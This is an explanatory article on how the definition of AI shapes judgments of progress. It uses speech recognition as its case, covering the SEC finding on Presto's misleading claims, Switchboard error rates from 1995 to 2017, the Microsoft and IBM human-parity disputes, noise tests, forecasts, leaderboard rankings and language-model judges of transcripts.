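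The SEC found that Presto had made misleading statements between November 2021 and May 2023. At first, Presto did not disclose that the speech recognition in the units it had installed belonged to another company. In 2022 it introduced a version based on its own technology and claimed that this removed the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still needed help from workers in other countries. The company agreed to stop such violations, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and its poor finances.

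The case did not depend on whether speech recognition is AI. In its order, the SEC describes the product as AI, and a stricter definition would not have helped Presto, since its claims about ownership and human workers would have been just as misleading without the term "AI". An investor needed to know who owned the recogniser and how many orders it could complete without a person, and a restaurant owner would ask the same questions before buying it.

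## Speech recognition as a measure of AI progress

How fast AI seems to have advanced also depends on what counts as AI. Speech recognition is a good example because researchers have measured it on similar recordings for decades. The best known are from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The best published word error rate on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 5.1% in 2017.

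### The Switchboard series

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collects the main results up to that year. ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, gives the same starting point. The best system in the official evaluation of April 1995 had an error rate of 43%, or 50% without adaptation to the speaker. The later figures come from the developers' own papers and from the slides of Saon's 2017 talk, *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

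| Year | System | Frame scorer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995* | best system in the evaluation | statistical | 43% |
| 1997* | best system in the evaluation | statistical | 35.1% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | statistical | 19.3% |
| 2004* | IBM | statistical | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Microsoft | neural | 16.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | neural | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | neural | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | neural | 6.6% |
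| 2016 | Microsoft | neural | 5.8% |
| early 2017 | IBM | neural | 5.5% |
| late 2017 | IBM | neural | 5.1% |

The results without an asterisk all come from the same 2.1 hours of Switchboard calls, which the standards institute NIST used in its 2000 evaluation. The others come from different test sets, so part of the early fall may reflect easier recordings. The deep network of 2011 clearly beat Gaussian mixtures trained on the same recordings. Its result was worse than the one from 2004, but its developers had trained it on only 309 hours of speech.

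The NIST evaluation also included CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family members. NIST (2000) reports that Cambridge's error rate on the two sets combined was 25.4%. Since the sets are almost the same size, its error rate on CallHome must have been about 31%, compared with 19.3% on Switchboard.

### Before and after neural networks

From 1995 to 2017, the error rate fell by 37.9 percentage points. Statistical recognisers accounted for 27.8 of those points, or 73%, by 2004. By this count, most of the progress came before neural networks took over.

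But percentage points give a lot of weight to early improvements. A fall from 40% to 20% is four times as large in points as a fall from 10% to 5%, though both halve the number of errors that somebody has to correct. One can count halvings instead:

number of halvings = log₂(old error rate / new error rate)

The fall from 43% to 15.2% amounts to 1.5 halvings and the fall from 15.2% to 5.1% to 1.6, so the two periods come out about equal. The starting year matters too. The table shows what share of the improvement came before neural networks:

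| Period | Before | After | Share before, in points | Share before, in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2017 | 43% → 15.2% | 15.2% → 5.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 2000–2017 | 19.3% → 15.2% | 15.2% → 5.1% | 29% | 18% |

The same record therefore supports answers from 18% to 73%, depending on the starting year and the scale. Anyone who uses it to show that neural networks transformed speech recognition, or merely continued an old trend, should state which year and scale they used.

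Only part of the later improvement came from better scoring of sound. Microsoft's 2016 system had an error rate of 7.3% with a language model based on word counts and 5.8% with neural language models. Measured in halvings of the error rate, that drop is about a quarter of the improvement from IBM's 2004 system to Microsoft's. Both companies' record systems were still hybrids, and they combined the outputs of several networks.

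The definitions of AI credit these periods differently:

| AI means… | Progress in AI, 1995–2004 | Progress in AI, 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| doing a task that takes intelligence in people | yes | yes |
| learning from data | yes | yes |
| using a neural network | no | yes |
| reasoning with explicit rules | no | no |
| what AI researchers work on | disputed | yes |
| what machines cannot yet do well | yes | yes, until they match people |

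Someone who equates AI with neural networks has to treat the first 1.5 halvings of the error rate as progress in something else, although the task and the measure were the same. If AI requires explicit rules, all of the halvings came from a competing approach.

The entry for AI researchers changes because the people who built these systems had begun to present their work as AI. The 2015 IBM paper does not compare its results with other achievements in AI. Two years later, Saon gave his talk as a member of "IBM Research AI" and opened it with the victories of Deep Blue at chess, Watson at a television quiz and AlphaGo at Go. Microsoft's researchers also began their 2016 paper with chess and Go. Machines had beaten champions at those games, but speech recognition had no champion, so the researchers had to decide which people to compare their systems with.

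### Microsoft's human transcribers

For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. The figure came from Lippmann's 1997 comparison of people and machines. Lippmann attributed it to a "personal communication", so nobody could check how it was measured.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) made their own measurement of human transcription accuracy. Microsoft sent dozens of hours of recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and the researchers added the NIST test recordings to one week's batch without comment. As with all of Microsoft's recordings, one transcriber wrote down what was said and a second listened to the recording and corrected the text.

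The human transcribers' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's recogniser had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced that it had reached human parity. The Switchboard test contains about 21,400 words, so the margin of 0.1 percentage points was roughly 21 words.

The human transcribers and the machine worked from the same short segments, which contained only one side of the conversation. This made the transcribers' task easier because the speakers didn't talk over each other, but also harder because the transcribers couldn't follow the exchange. Pierce had argued that human listeners rely on their sense of what a conversation is about, and the test removed part of that context.

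The transcribers and the recogniser made mostly similar errors, mainly on short words such as "and", "is" and "it". The main exception was that the recogniser often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh", which the transcribers rarely confused. People say "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on, whereas they say "uh" to signal that they want to continue speaking themselves. The mistake added only about 0.2 percentage points to the recogniser's error rate, but it would matter more in a program that used these words to decide whose turn it was to speak. Xiong and colleagues suspected that inconsistent training transcripts had caused it.

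### IBM's reply

Researchers at IBM found the 5.9% error rate surprisingly high and hired their own transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful procedure. The transcription company Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their earlier work and taught them the transcription rules for these recordings. The transcribers listened to the audio three or four times and took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech. A senior transcriber then checked each transcript.

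| Transcriber or recogniser | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, checked | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, checked | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, checked | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser, early 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's recogniser, late 2017 | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Saon and colleagues took the best of the three transcribers as the human standard and concluded that machines had not reached it. On Switchboard, this conclusion depended on which transcriber they chose. IBM's recogniser of early 2017 was already slightly better than transcriber 1, and by the end of the year it had matched transcriber 2. Microsoft's next recogniser also reached 5.1%.

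On CallHome, the choice of human error rate hardly matters, because all three transcribers had rates between 6.9% and 8.7% even before the senior transcriber's check, well below those of any recogniser. IBM's late-2017 system made almost 50% more errors than the best transcriber. Microsoft's transcribers had done much worse than IBM's, mainly because they left words out. They omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 for IBM's best transcriber. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals may avoid writing words they are unsure of, or may be under pressure to work fast.

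Microsoft had therefore measured the accuracy a customer got from an ordinary transcription service, while IBM had measured how accurately selected people could transcribe with plenty of time. An earlier study of different telephone calls (cited in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, 2019) had found a similar range of error rates, from 4.1% for very careful transcription to 9.6% for quick work. Microsoft's baseline is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service, but it is too low a standard for a claim about the limits of human hearing.

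IBM's researchers had another objection, which would apply regardless of how well people did on the test. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, so the recogniser had learned from most of the voices it was tested on. The training speech also consisted almost entirely of calls between strangers, like those in the Switchboard test, and included very little that resembled CallHome. Saon and colleagues considered their system's average error rate over six test sets, about 8%, a more realistic estimate of its performance.

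### Errors in the answer key

Both companies scored people and machines against reference transcripts made by other people. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective standard beyond human transcription. With read speech, an evaluator at least has the text the speaker was reading. If the reference for a conversation says "and" where the speaker said "in", the scoring counts a transcriber's correct "in" as an error.

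At error rates of around 5%, flaws in the reference transcripts and scoring rules matter a great deal. By 2022 the lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected the transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered that figure to 2.3%. Nearly half of the measured errors had therefore come from the transcripts and rules, so a difference of 0.1 points between a recogniser and a team of transcribers means little on this test.

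These human error rates also apply only to particular recordings, as the difference between the Switchboard and CallHome results shows. According to *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), people sometimes mistook the 5.1 to 5.9% from Switchboard for a general human error rate.

Under a frontier-based definition, transcribing a call between strangers stopped counting as AI in 2016 if the standard is Microsoft's human transcribers, or in late 2017 if it is IBM's best transcriber. Transcribing a call between sisters still counted as AI in late 2017.

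### People against machines in noise

Switchboard recordings are fairly clean, and human listeners have traditionally had their greatest advantage in noise. Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff tested this in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024) by comparing native listeners of British English with small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Some recordings had steady noise with the same frequency profile as speech, some had background noise from a pub, and some came from speakers wearing face masks.

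People did better than every recogniser except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in every condition but pub noise, where people still had the advantage. Pub noise is full of other voices, so a listener has to keep track of the right one, while a steady hiss covers up sound evenly. The pub condition is close to Pierce's noisy train of 1969.

### Forecasts

In 2015, when IBM's error rate on Switchboard was 8.0%, Saon and colleagues predicted that machines would match human accuracy on it "within the next decade", but expected this to take several orders of magnitude more training data. IBM's recogniser matched the company's best human transcriber only two years later, with the same roughly 2,000 hours of speech. The forecast was too cautious, though the human benchmark had also changed. In 2015 the researchers had taken 4% as the human error rate, and the record under the official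 scoring rules was still above that in 2022.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech recognition company in the 1980s, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. People still typed most of their text in 2009, and *Newsweek* listed widespread speech recognition among his failed predictions that year. In a 2010 review of his own forecasts, Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely or essentially correct.

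The forecast was about how many people would use the technology, so its failure is weak evidence of how well the technology worked. Dictation software in 2009 was good enough for many users, but people also type for other reasons, such as working in an open-plan office or wanting to revise a sentence while writing it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. One was to transcribe speech in a variety of accents and in a noisy environment "as well as a typical human can". The median estimate for a 50% chance of success was 7.8 years, or early 2024.

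That estimate now looks about right. "A typical human" is a lower standard than the professionals IBM selected. In Patman and Chodroff's test, Whisper had already outperformed ordinary listeners in most conditions by 2024, and Qwen3-ASR has since done much better than Whisper on noisy Mandarin. The evidence on accents is weaker, because Patman and Chodroff's listeners heard speech in an accent they knew, and recognisers still do worse with some groups of speakers than with others. The milestone also doesn't specify whether the machine must match a person in every accent or only on average, and a recogniser could meet one of these standards but not the other.

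### How firm are the rankings?

No single test has replaced Switchboard. The 2025 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual report on progress in AI, still covered speech recognition, but its benchmark was a collection of BBC television clips originally meant for lip-reading. Developers now more often cite the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. It orders recognisers by their average word error rate on several collections of English speech.

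On 30 October 2025, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen ranked first with an average of about 5.6%, and IBM's Granite Speech ranked second with about 5.7%, a gap of 0.11 percentage points.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined whether such gaps mean anything. He took the top 20 of the 39 recognisers on the leaderboard that day and compared each with every other, which makes 190 pairs. For each pair, he checked whether the one with the better average also met three modest conditions. Because this leaderboard had only eight collections of recordings, the last two are easy to state in concrete terms:

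- **Size:** the average difference is more than a fifth of the amount by which the difference varies between collections. In 30% of pairs it was not.
- **Consistency:** the better recogniser wins on at least five of the eight collections. In 35% of pairs it did not.
- **Stability:** removing any one collection leaves the order unchanged. In 32% of pairs it did not.

In 46% of pairs, the recogniser with the better average failed at least one of these conditions. When Oh also applied the Wilcoxon test, a standard significance test, there was a significant difference in only 17 of 190 pairs (9%). If all 20 recognisers had been equally good, one would expect up to nine or ten such differences by chance.

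With only eight collections, however, the significance test is very strict. In its usual form, a recogniser can pass only if it wins on at least six of the eight, and any losses must be among the smallest differences. Eight averages are therefore too few to put most of the top 20 in order, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good. A difference that is consistent within one collection of thousands of sentences could still be real, and it might matter a lot to someone whose recordings resemble that collection.

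For measuring progress, the ranking of the best recognisers matters less than their error rates. A drop from 43% to 5.1% is far too large for a different choice of recordings to explain. But when a new recogniser takes first place by a tenth of a point, that is weak evidence that speech recognition has advanced at all.

### What word error rate misses

Word error rate can also produce a stable ranking and still measure the wrong thing, because it ignores how much each mistake changes the meaning. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how often it agrees with human judgement. They used a French dataset in which people had seen a correct transcript and chosen the better of two faulty ones. They then gave several language models the same choice and required them to explain their reasoning before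 answering.

The table covers the cases where all the human judges agreed. A tie means both transcripts had the same score. The embedding measure converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists.

| Measure | Agrees with people | Tie | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Best embedding measure | 90% | – | 10% |
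| GPT-4.1 | 94% | – | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | – | 8% |

Word error rate did worst, mostly because it often gave both transcripts the same score. When the scores differed, they matched people's preferences in 82% of cases. Character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, matched them in 93% of the cases where its scores differed, about as often as GPT-4.1. Neither measure takes meaning into account. Character error rate would count "Thursday" for "Tuesday" as a smaller error than "a" for "the", because the first pair differs by two letters and the second by three.

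Language models are not always better judges. The smallest one in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, agreed with people only half the time, no better than chance. In a follow-up paper, *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models sort single transcripts into four classes: identical, useful, bad and incomprehensible. A customer would learn more from "3% of sentences are incomprehensible" than from an average error rate. But the French collection has no human labels of this kind, so the researchers could only check the classes against another automatic measure.

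Such judges would also make it harder to follow progress over decades. Anyone can still calculate the word error rate of a transcript from 1995 and get the same result as an evaluator did then, if they use the same reference and scoring rules. A score from GPT-4.1 depends on a particular commercial model, and its successor may judge the same transcript differently. To compare recognisers across many years, researchers would have to keep the old transcripts and have one model judge them all again.
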